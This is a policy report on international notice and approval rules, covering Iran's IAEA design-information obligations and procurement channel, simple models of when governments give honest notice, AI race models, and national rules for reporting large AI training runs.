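
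Iran has a limited right to refuse inspectors. The Agency needs Iran's consent for each inspector it assigns to the country, and must propose someone else if Iran objects. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the Agency's 35-nation Board of Governors can take up the matter.

Article XII of the IAEA's founding Statute, opened for signature in 1956, lets the Agency examine and approve the design of a reactor or other plant, but only to make sure that the plant will not serve a military purpose, meets health and safety standards and can be inspected effectively. This power applies to "Agency projects", in which a state asks the IAEA to help it obtain nuclear material or equipment, and to other arrangements in which the parties ask the Agency to apply safeguards.

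Even if Iran's agreement is read as one of those other arrangements, it does not seem to give the Agency a veto over Iranian plants. Article XII grants its powers only "to the extent relevant", and the agreement's own list of purposes for design information does not include approval. The Agency's legal adviser told the Board in March 2009 that the Agency's authority to apply safeguards in a country comes from a separate agreement, normally with that country (the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009)). It also makes practical sense to treat Iran's agreement differently from a request for IAEA fuel. The Agency can set conditions on fuel it supplies and later take it back, but it has no such hold over a state that builds a plant with its own materials.

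The UN Security Council can forbid a country to build or run a nuclear plant, as it tried to do with Iran. In resolutions adopted between 2006 and 2010, it ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium (raising the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs use) and to stop building a heavy-water reactor at Arak. Iran did not comply with most of the resolutions' provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019).

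### Code 3.1

Iran's safeguards agreement requires design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters a new plant. Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, a more detailed set of rules, sets the exact deadline. The 1976 version required a state to report a plant "normally no later than 180 days" before the plant was due to receive nuclear material (Carnegie Endowment, 2009). The Board changed this in 1992. Under modified Code 3.1, a state must send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build the plant or to authorise its construction, whichever comes first.

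Suppose a government decides on 1 January 2020 to build an enrichment plant, and plans to bring in the first uranium on 1 January 2024. Under the older rule, it could wait until 5 July 2023 to tell the IAEA. Under the modified rule, it would have to do so in January 2020. The older rule's 180 days were a kind of waiting period before uranium arrived, but not before building began, so the government could have finished the plant before telling anyone.

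The Agency found that 180 days' notice did not give it enough time to prepare safeguards. By then the plant's walls and pipes are usually in place, which makes it harder to add a measuring point or close off a route someone could use to remove material. With several years' notice, inspectors can ask for changes while the plant is still being designed. The state can refuse, but changes cost it much less at that stage.

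The length of notice also affects what other countries can do about a secret plant. In the example, if a foreign intelligence service found the site in 2022, the government could reply that it had always meant to report the plant in 2023, and it would not have missed a deadline under the older rule. Under the modified rule, an unreported enrichment plant is a breach from the day the government decides to build it. The other countries still have to show that the building is for enrichment, and a satellite photograph of a tunnel entrance doesn't show what the owner plans to install inside.

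### Fordow

Iran accepted the modified rule in a letter of 26 February 2003, shortly after the discovery of a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. On 29 March 2007, days after the Security Council tightened its sanctions, Iran wrote that it would return to the 180-day rule. The Agency's director general replied the next day that Iran could not make this change alone.

The text of the safeguards agreement supports the Agency. Under Article 39, Iran and the Agency may extend or change the Subsidiary Arrangements "by agreement". Iran argued that its parliament had never ratified the modified rule, but the Carnegie Endowment points out that Subsidiary Arrangements do not need ratification, and that an exchange of letters is the usual way to accept them. Iran had also applied the rule for four years before it raised this objection.

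It is less clear how serious the breach was. The legal adviser told the Board that Iran's conduct was inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements, but found it difficult to call this a breach of the safeguards agreement itself. That agreement requires information only "as early as possible", and the Agency had accepted the 180-day rule as good enough for about 22 years. In 2009, more than 60 countries with little or no nuclear material were not yet bound by anything like the modified rule.

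The legal adviser took a firmer view of the Arak reactor. Iran had already sent the Agency design information about it, but refused to let inspectors compare the building with the drawings. Iran argued that a visit so early in construction was not justified under the 180-day rule. The legal adviser answered that Code 3.1 sets only the date for sending information, and that the Agency may inspect at any stage. Iran's refusal was therefore inconsistent with the safeguards agreement itself.

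On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence services had been watching it. The plant was at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, and had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. American officials believed Iran had disclosed the plant only because it had learned that they knew about it.

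Iran brought the first uranium into Fordow in late 2011, about two years after its letter giving notice of the plant. That notice was more than a year and a half early under the 180-day rule, but about two years late under the modified rule, because Iran itself said it had begun the project in the second half of 2007. So whether Iran's silence was lawful depended almost entirely on whether its March 2007 letter had any effect.

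Iran said it decided to build Fordow a few months after that letter, which helped its case. But the IAEA had satellite images of construction at the site from 2006, and other information that design work on the plant began that year. If design work did begin then, Iran decided to build Fordow while it still accepted the modified rule, and broke the rule even on its own view of the law. The images alone do not prove this, because Iran said the tunnels had first served another purpose.

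The late notice still had some value. Inspectors visited Fordow in October 2009 and had two years to prepare before uranium arrived. They could not stop Iran from finishing the plant, but Iran could no longer use it in secret.

### The Isfahan plant

In July 2015, Iran reached a nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and agreed to apply modified Code 3.1 in full. The United States left the deal in May 2018. In February 2021, Iran again stopped applying modified Code 3.1, along with other parts of the deal. It said it was entitled to do so because the other side had broken its promises.

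This argument would work if Iran's duty came only from the deal. The IAEA holds that the duty dates from the 2003 letter, which was part of a separate agreement with the Agency and did not depend on American sanctions. Under Article 22 of the safeguards agreement, Iran or the Agency could take such a dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision would be binding. Neither has publicly asked for this, so no independent tribunal has ruled on whether a state may withdraw from the rule unilaterally.

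In February 2024 the Agency reported that Iran had broken the rule by starting work on a power reactor near Darkhovin without first telling the Agency, according to FDD's *Iran Failed to Declare New Nuclear Facility, IAEA Reports* (2024). FDD, an American policy institute, had campaigned against the 2015 deal. Iranian officials had spoken publicly for years about a plant in that area, but inspectors still needed the design.

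A more serious case followed on 12 June 2025, when the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The Agency planned to inspect the plant on the morning of 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined. Inspectors have still not seen the plant. In November 2026 the Agency did not know its exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

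Under the modified rule, Iran should have reported this plant when it decided to build it. Under the 180-day rule, the declaration might have been in time, depending on when uranium was due to arrive. Under either rule, a declaration that names a plant without giving its location is of little use to inspectors. Iran may also fear that disclosing the location would help Israel or the United States choose a target. The Agency has to keep safeguards information confidential, but Iran may not want to rely on that when its declared plants have just been bombed.

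In June 2026 the Board again stressed Iran's "legal obligation to implement modified Code 3.1" and said that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement on its own (IAEA, 2026). In a joint statement that September, the UK, the United States, France and Germany accused Iran of developing new facilities while still ignoring the rule (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

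On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The breach behind the vote was Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, not its use of the older notice rule, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The newspaper expected little action from the Council, where Russia and China can veto any new measure.

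### The procurement channel

The 2015 deal also created a "procurement channel" for Iran's nuclear purchases. UN sanctions had banned most nuclear sales to Iran. Resolution 2231, in which the Security Council endorsed the deal, allowed suppliers to sell Iran listed goods if they first obtained approval. The lists covered both equipment made for nuclear plants and "dual-use" goods that ordinary factories also buy, such as special valves, pumps and carbon fibre.

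Suppose a German firm wanted to sell listed pressure gauges to an Iranian chemical works. The German government, not the firm or the Iranian buyer, had to send a proposal to the Security Council. The proposal named the goods, the seller, the buyer, the place and the purpose, and included a certificate from the Iranian authorities. It then went to the Procurement Working Group, whose members were the seven states in the deal, including Iran. An EU official coordinated the group's work.

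Each member had 20 working days to answer, and any member could ask for ten more. If all seven agreed, or if nobody had objected by the thirtieth working day, the group recommended approval. Under this silence rule, a single objection was enough to block the sale. Two members could ask the Joint Commission, the deal's main supervisory body, to reconsider a blocked proposal within ten working days. But the Commission also decided by consensus, so the government that had objected could block the proposal again.

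The recommendation then went to the Security Council. It took effect after five working days unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it. Any permanent member could veto such a resolution, so a government that failed to stop a sale in the working group had little chance of stopping it in the Council. The process took at most about eight weeks, or ten if the proposal went to the Joint Commission.

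After approval, Iran had to let IAEA inspectors into the places where it planned to use equipment made for nuclear plants. For dual-use goods, it had to let the exporting state check how the buyer used them. By contrast, the UN committee on the Central African Republic could rely only on promises.

Some sales required notice but not approval. These included fuel and equipment for light-water reactors (the most common type of power reactor), such as Iran's Russian-built plant at Bushehr, and goods and services for certain work that the deal itself called for, such as rebuilding the Arak reactor. The supplying government had to notify the Security Council and, in some cases, the Joint Commission.

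### Why there were so few proposals

States had submitted 16 proposals by June 2017, according to a report to the UN Security Council (2017). They submitted another 26 by the end of 2018, eight of them in the second half of 2017. The table combines the June 2017 figures with 2018 figures from reports to the UN Security Council (2018) and, for the second half of 2018, a later report to the Council.

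| Proposals submitted | Number | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Undecided at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to June 2017 | 16 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| December 2017 to December 2018 | 18 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The 2018 approvals are the working group's recommendations, which the Council could still have rejected. King's College London's *Latest report of the UNSG on UNSCR2231* (2018) gives a running total of 37 proposals in June 2018, and five more arrived in the next six months. That makes 42 in almost three years, or about 14 a year, for a country of about 80 million people with a large oil and chemical industry.

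Refusals were rare, but a supplier who expects one can withdraw the proposal first, so the figures don't record a refusal. This seems to have happened in 2018. Three proposals were undecided in June, and by December the group had recommended refusing one and the state that proposed the other two had withdrawn them. Even if every withdrawal is counted as a refusal, the group approved most of the proposals in the table that reached a result.

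In January 2017 the UN Security Council heard that the group had also met its deadlines for handling proposals so far. The Secretary-General had received no reports of nuclear sales that bypassed the channel, but smugglers hide their sales, and illegal purchases would have been hard to find so soon.

The threat of a veto may still have deterred suppliers. A firm had to reveal its customer and its product to seven governments, including those of its competitors, and wait up to ten weeks for an answer, and any one of those governments could veto the sale. Some firms probably decided that a small order of valves wasn't worth the trouble. Nobody can count the proposals that suppliers never made, so a low number of refusals is weak evidence that the veto did no harm.

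American sanctions are a better explanation for what happened after May 2018. When the United States left the deal, it lost its seat in the working group and its power to block proposals there. If that power had been the main obstacle, the number of proposals should have risen, but it fell from 13 in the six months to June 2018 to five in the next six months, all five from one country. Washington was restoring sanctions that could shut foreign firms and banks out of the American market if they traded with Iran, and UN approval did not protect them.

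From late June to December 2022, states submitted no proposals through the approval route, but they sent the Council eight notifications of work that needed no approval, according to a report to the UN Security Council (2022). The two rules covered different goods, so we can't conclude from these figures that the approval rule drove suppliers away. Much of the notified trade was also between Iran and Russia, whose state nuclear company was already running projects in Iran and had less to lose in the American market than most Western firms.

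The working group had no proposals to review between December 2024 and May 2025, but it still met five times, bringing its total to 99 meetings (Sekeris, 2025, *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council*).

### The return of sanctions

On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany told the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep the deal. Under resolution 2231, the old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that. A resolution to continue the relief failed without a veto on 19 September, when it won only four of the nine votes it needed. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

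The procurement channel ended when the old sanctions came back, because resolution 2231 provided that its approval procedure would lapse in that case. Most listed nuclear goods were banned again, with a few exceptions.

Iran, Russia and China say that the three European governments had no right to bring the sanctions back. But they also hold that resolution 2231 and all its restrictions expired on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal was formally adopted, so even on their view the channel would have ended soon.

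The dispute therefore leaves suppliers in different countries under different rules. In September 2026 the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) called on all UN members to apply the restored sanctions in full. A European firm is now banned from selling Iran a listed pump, while Russia and China recognise no UN restriction on the same sale.

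## When honest notice pays, and what a veto changes

A government that is required to notify other states can send the notice, or keep quiet and hope nobody finds out. Iran had this choice over Fordow, and so does any army planning an exercise slightly above the notification threshold. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate what the choice depends on and why a veto makes silence more attractive.

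### A model of honest notice

Let e be the net cost of giving notice, which is the harm from exposing secrets less the benefit of reassuring others. Let p be the chance that others find an activity the government has hidden, and c the cost to the government if they do. Hiding then costs p × c on average, so notice pays when

e ≤ p × c

If others must approve the activity, the government also risks a refusal. Let q be the chance of refusal and V the value the government loses if it happens. Applying pays when

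e + (q × V) ≤ p × c

Suppose e is 2, c is 10, q is 0.4 and V is 20. Under a notice-only arrangement, the government does better to be honest if others would find at least one hidden activity in five. Under approval, the government loses 2 + 8 = 10 by being honest, so it does better to hide unless detection is certain (p = 1.0).

| Rule | Cost of honesty | Detection chance needed if c = 10 | Cost of being caught needed if p = 0.5 |
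|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | 2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Approval, 10% chance of refusal | 4 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Approval, 40% chance of refusal | 10 | 1.0 | 20 |
| Approval, 50% chance of refusal | 12 | No chance is high enough | 24 |

The net disadvantage of giving honest notice, e, can be negative, as it probably was when Russia warned Washington before the Dnipro strike. A limit on the activity raises e if giving honest notice would mean admitting a violation, as it would have for Germany with the Bismarck.

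Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, find a similar pattern in a model of tariff treaties. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each responds to cheating by raising its tariffs again for a time. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs only two periods of punishment. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The more governments have to give up under a treaty, the heavier the punishment for cheating must be, and they give up more under a veto than under a duty of notice.

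### The harm that a veto can prevent

The model includes only losses to the government planning the activity. A veto exists to protect others, and its value to them depends on which governments apply for approval.

Suppose ten governments each plan an activity. Six plans are harmless and certain to be approved, and the other four are certain to be refused. The average chance of refusal is still 0.4, but each government knows whether its own plan would be refused. The six with harmless plans lose only 2 by applying, so they apply if p is at least 0.2. The other four would lose 22 by applying, more than the 10 they would lose if caught hiding, so they hide however good the detection is.

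If p is 0.5, others will find two of the four harmful activities on average. If they find them early enough to stop them, the veto prevents half the harm. Under notice alone, all ten governments would report and could go ahead, so the veto would be better unless the warning let the others avoid at least half the harm, for instance by calling up reservists or moving people out of danger. If the others usually find hidden activities too late to stop them, the veto prevents little, and they lose the warning that notice would have given them.

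The model also leaves out bargaining. France used its veto over Russian weapons for the Central African Republic to obtain promises of safer storage, so a threatened refusal can improve a plan without stopping it. The model doesn't account for honest mistakes either, or for governments that report an activity but lie about its size. A government may also apply, be refused and then proceed in secret, although others will know where to look because it applied.

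### When checking is dangerous

In the model, better checks raise p and make honesty more attractive. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that governments may still reject such checks because inspectors who confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it.

Their model has two states, one of which may arm in secret. The other watches, and can respond by arming too or by attacking. The first state can open itself to monitoring by admitting inspectors, allowing flights over its territory or voluntarily reporting information. A notice is therefore a form of openness. Openness makes secret arming easier to detect, but it can also give the other state an advantage in a war.

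An agreement to limit arms therefore has to meet two requirements. One, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement, is the minimum level of monitoring needed to keep states from gaining by cheating. Suppose that secret arming costs 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of success in each round. Success is worth 50 more to the cheat than getting caught, and the agreement itself is worth 10. If later rounds count as much as the present one, the expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. The cheat loses the agreement if the arming succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if it fails and the other state detects the attempt. For the expected loss to reach 4, the chance of detection must be at least one in three. If success is worth 90 more than getting caught, the chance must be at least 78 per cent.

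The security requirement sets a maximum for monitoring, which must not reveal so much that the other state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If that happens once the detection chance passes 60 per cent, an agreement is possible in the first example but not in the second, even though both states would gain from one.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War fits this argument. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American intelligence had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting against him. Full access might have shown that Iraq had no forbidden weapons, but it would also have helped the plotters.

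The United States and the Soviet Union limited how much inspections would expose when they negotiated their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They dropped an American proposal for inspections anywhere at any time. Instead, a sensor at one missile factory would detect whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of permitted missiles.

Coe and Vaynman also argue that the naval powers could limit large warships between the wars because spies could monitor the ships without inspections. This is convincing for the number of ships but less so for their size. Downs and colleagues report that, under the earlier Washington treaty, two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. The navies avoided exposing their shipyards to inspectors,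 but they had to accept that some declared weights were false.

Once a state accepts inspections, it faces this exposure whether its notices are true or false. The risk may therefore do more to keep states out of an agreement than to make members lie. China's reluctance to give the United States a full day's notice of missile tests may be an example.

A third party such as the International Atomic Energy Agency can help by checking compliance and keeping whatever else it learns confidential. But the inspected state has to trust the agency, and Iran may not. Better satellites and other outside sensors avoid this problem because the state does not have to let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman also expect open societies to reach agreements more easily, since outsiders already know more about them.

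### What rivals do when they know each other's progress

A notice may also change how hard rivals compete. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.

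If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on its "enmity". At an enmity of 0, it values a rival's success as much as its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and µ is 2. If each knows only its own capability, in equilibrium each chooses a safety level of half that capability. A leader with a capability of 1 therefore chooses 0.5, whatever its rival's capability. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the rival. If the rival's capability is 0.9, the leader's safety level drops to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 90 per cent. If the rival's capability is 0.2, the leader's safety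 level rises to 0.8 and the chance falls to 20 per cent.

So publicity makes a close race more dangerous and an uneven one safer. The average depends on how common close races are, how hostile the teams are and how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Conditions | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
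|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information generally increases the danger. The clearest example is that teams are always safest when they don't know even their own capability. But a duty of notice cannot create that ignorance. It can only move teams from knowing their own capability towards knowing each other's, and the table shows that this step can raise or lower the risk.

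Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. They model two states racing for a dangerous military technology, in which a disaster would harm both equally. Performance is again capability minus safety, but luck also matters. The chance that state 1 wins is

exp(m × k₁) / [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

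Here k₁ and k₂ measure the two states' performance, and m is how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6 and 99 per cent if m is 50.

When m is low, cutting corners on safety gains a state little, so a state that knows it has a close rival has less reason to do it. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, for example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. The switch therefore comes well before a small lead makes victory certain. At low enmity, publicity may not add any danger.

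Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to rise as a technology matures and researchers learn which steps lead to success. They compare two Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without proving its claims. Thinking it was far behind, the United States built missiles quickly, and in 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. In their view, credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented that race. But when the Soviet Union openly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months.

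These cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it. Nobody measured m in either race, which the authors admit is hard to do, and the two countries had other reasons to compete. Everyone could also see that Sputnik had succeeded, while notice of a planned activity may reveal much less about the planner's capability.

Both models assume that the available information is true and fixed, so states cannot lie, spy, choose what to disclose or show a rival how careful they are being. They cannot negotiate either, although Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information may help when each state can make its own restraint depend on the other's. The models therefore give a reason to be careful about announcing how close a rival is in a decisive race, but they do not compare notice with a veto. In a related model from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile state that is behind uses a risky technology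 only if it catches up with the leader, so publicity need not provoke every trailing state.

### The five cases side by side

The table puts the main features of the five preceding cases next to each other.

| Case | Waiting period | Independent check | Cost of non-compliance | Membership | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warships, 1936–39 | 120 days | Attachés and spies | No fixed penalty; rivals might build more | Britain, France and the United States; Germany and the Soviet Union through separate treaties; Japan outside | Germany understated the Bismarck's weight; Japan's secrecy led the others to raise the size limit |
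| Exercises in Europe, since 1975 | 21 days, later 42, with an exemption for surprise drills | Satellites, observers and a few compulsory inspections a year | Protests and embarrassment | Nearly all of Europe, the United States and Canada | Most states still take part; Russia ignored Ukraine's questions before invading |
| American and Russian missile launches, since 1988 | 24 hours | Satellites and radar | Alarm and protests | The two countries; China has a similar agreement only with Russia | Notices appear to continue |
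| Arms for the Central African Republic, 2013–24 | 20 days for notice; no fixed date for approval | UN experts, using serial numbers | Usually little | All UN members | The Security Council replaced most approvals with notice, then freed the government from both |
| Iran's nuclear plants and purchases | 180 days before nuclear material arrives, or notice on deciding to build; up to ten weeks for approval of purchases | International inspectors and foreign intelligence | Report to the Security Council, and possible sanctions | Nearly all states without nuclear weapons for plants; Iran and its suppliers for purchases | Iran announced Fordow late under the stricter rule; few suppliers sought approval |

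Longer waits did not go with better results. Missile launches have the shortest waiting period and probably the best record, while Germany lied about the Bismarck under a rule that required a 120-day wait. The results match the strength of independent checks more closely than the length of the wait. But a launch notice also gives away little and reveals no breach of a limit, so we cannot use the table to separate the effect of a high p from that of a low e.

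The effect of penalties is just as hard to judge. Iran risked heavier penalties than a state that failed to announce an exercise, but it also had more to gain from keeping a plant secret. The Central African embargo comes closest to a direct comparison of notice and approval, because the Council applied first one rule and then the other to the same types of rifle, but the experts' reports do not show how many deliveries suppliers hid before and after the change.

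### Would states have given notice anyway?

A good record of notices may be weak evidence that the rule requiring them changed what states did. States choose which agreements to join and help write the terms, so they may promise notice only of activities they would have disclosed anyway.

Downs and colleagues compare this to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make as few mistakes as before because it has switched to easier music. For a treaty, the difficulty of the music corresponds to how far states must depart from what they would have done without it. By that measure, much arms control required little. The interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet land-based long-range missile launchers when the United States was not building any more. Downs and colleagues find nothing wrong with such treaties, but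 warn against expecting equally good compliance with more demanding ones.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested the point on a commitment that members of the International Monetary Fund make not to restrict payments for foreign trade and other current transactions. Earlier research had found that states that made the commitment were up to 27 per cent less likely to impose restrictions. But von Stein's data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997 show that the change began about four years before they signed, when the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. In those years, future signatories behaved much like countries that had already signed. The Fund also encouraged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions, so signing was partly a result of good behaviour.

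Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract states that already behave well and still constrain them later. They criticised von Stein's statistical method, compared more closely matched cases, and still found a significant treaty effect, close to the earlier estimate. The disagreement depends partly on statistical assumptions, and it concerns currency rules, so neither side's figure applies to military notices.

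The timing of agreements also makes their effects hard to judge. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* finds, according to New Books Network's summary, that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible. A new leader might open up military sites and sign an agreement for the same reason, and the agreement would then get credit for the openness.

Selection matters less for missile launches than it first appears. The United States and Russia may give up little by announcing launches that the other can detect anyway, but a notice arrives the day before, while satellites detect a missile only after it has left the ground. Even if both governments would have sent some warnings without the 1988 agreement, it gave them a common deadline and a route to the right officials.

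Selection by membership is less of a problem with arms embargoes, because they bind every UN member. But the experts mostly recorded failures, so their reports don't show what share of suppliers complied.

Iran's conduct shows how a state can opt out of a rule after joining. If Iran already had Fordow in mind when it said it was leaving the stricter notice rule, its earlier years under that rule are poor evidence that it would have given notice when it had something to hide.

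## National rules on reporting AI training runs

No treaty yet requires a state to announce large AI training runs on its territory. Existing duties are set by national rules, which require companies to report to their own government or to one whose market they want to sell in. A government that promised to warn other states about planned runs would depend on these reports to learn about them.

### Estimating the size of a run

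Most of these rules apply above a set amount of computing. They measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate the total with a short formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each usually a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The computer first multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. It then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

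The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, but well under half the 10²⁶ threshold in several American rules. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ with the same number of parameters. The thresholds in a draft treaty would start far lower, at about 10²².

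A developer chooses both numbers before the run, so it can report the size in advance with fair accuracy. Outsiders who don't know them can estimate the size from the hardware. Each Nvidia H100 chip that Meta used performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At the lower rate, 16,000 chips would need about 69 days for a run of this size. Even at peak speed, they would have fallen just short of 10²⁶ operations in that time.

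The formula gives a wrong estimate if someone counts the wrong parameters. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. With those 37 billion and V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. With all 671 billion, it gives about six times the threshold.

Developers also train models in stages. In later stages, the model often produces large numbers of practice answers, which takes computing power. If a rule counted only the computing used in the largest stage, a company could stay below the threshold by dividing the work, much as an army can split an exercise into smaller drills. The EU and California both add up the computing used across stages.

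### The American order of 2023

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the only American rule to require notice of training before it began. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to demand reports from any company that was training, or intended to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

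These companies had to tell the federal government about current and planned training, their protections against theft, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. The cluster reports offered a partial check on the training reports. The threshold for reporting a cluster was 10²⁰ operations a second, and a cluster running at that speed can complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. An owner who reported a cluster but no training could therefore expect questions.

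The order did not say how far ahead of a run companies had to give notice. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on runs under way or planned for the next six months. A company that planned and started a run between two reports would therefore have reported it only after it began. Officials could have asked follow-up questions, but neither the order nor the proposal set a waiting period or let them delay or forbid a run.

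President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized its proposal. The order had lasted less than fifteen months, which was too short to learn whether companies would report honestly.

Trump signed an order of his own on 2 June 2026. It asks developers to give the government access to advanced models for a month before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). An earlier draft asked for 90 days, but Trump postponed signing it after industry objected, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports. PPC Land sees the same logic in the 2023 and 2026 orders, because both let the government examine powerful models before the public can use them. But the new order is voluntary and covers finished models, so officials may test a model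 without having known that the company was building it.

### The European Union's two weeks

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will.

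Developers usually know early how much compute a training run will use, because they have to reserve the chips. The Commission's guidance of July 2025 tells them to estimate the total before they start the main run, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. If a company finalizes its plans in January for a run in May, the Commission should hear about it more than three months ahead. If the company finalizes them on 1 May and starts on 5 May, its notice is due by 15 May, ten days into the run. The company doesn't need a reply in either case, so the rule requires only notice, as with Northland's letter about its exercise.

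In its notice, the developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size. The Commission can reject this argument. It can also apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold if it finds the model capable enough. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.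 A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million, far more than a state usually pays for breaking the notice rules on arms deliveries or military exercises.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as 24 August, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq, 2026) gives 29 August. Some requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers fall short, the office can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq. The requests did not cover companies' plans for future training runs.

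The Commission's powers are strongest once a developer wants to sell a model. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets it demand measures against a serious risk. The Commission might try to use this power on a model still in training, but the developer would have a good defence, because the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. A company that trains a model only for its own researchers, and never offers it in Europe, may not have to notify the Commission.

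The exemption for unreleased models matters because they can still be harmful. Developers increasingly use their models to build the next ones, so a company could gain most of a model's value without releasing it. For a company that does want European customers, the Commission's power over sales is a threat even before training starts, since few boards would approve an expensive run for a product that Europe might ban.

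### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes its threshold of 10²⁶ operations from the 2023 order. The law applies to a company as soon as it starts training a model it intends to take past that threshold, but it doesn't require the company to tell anyone that training has started. The company must publish a report on the model by the day of release, report any serious incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

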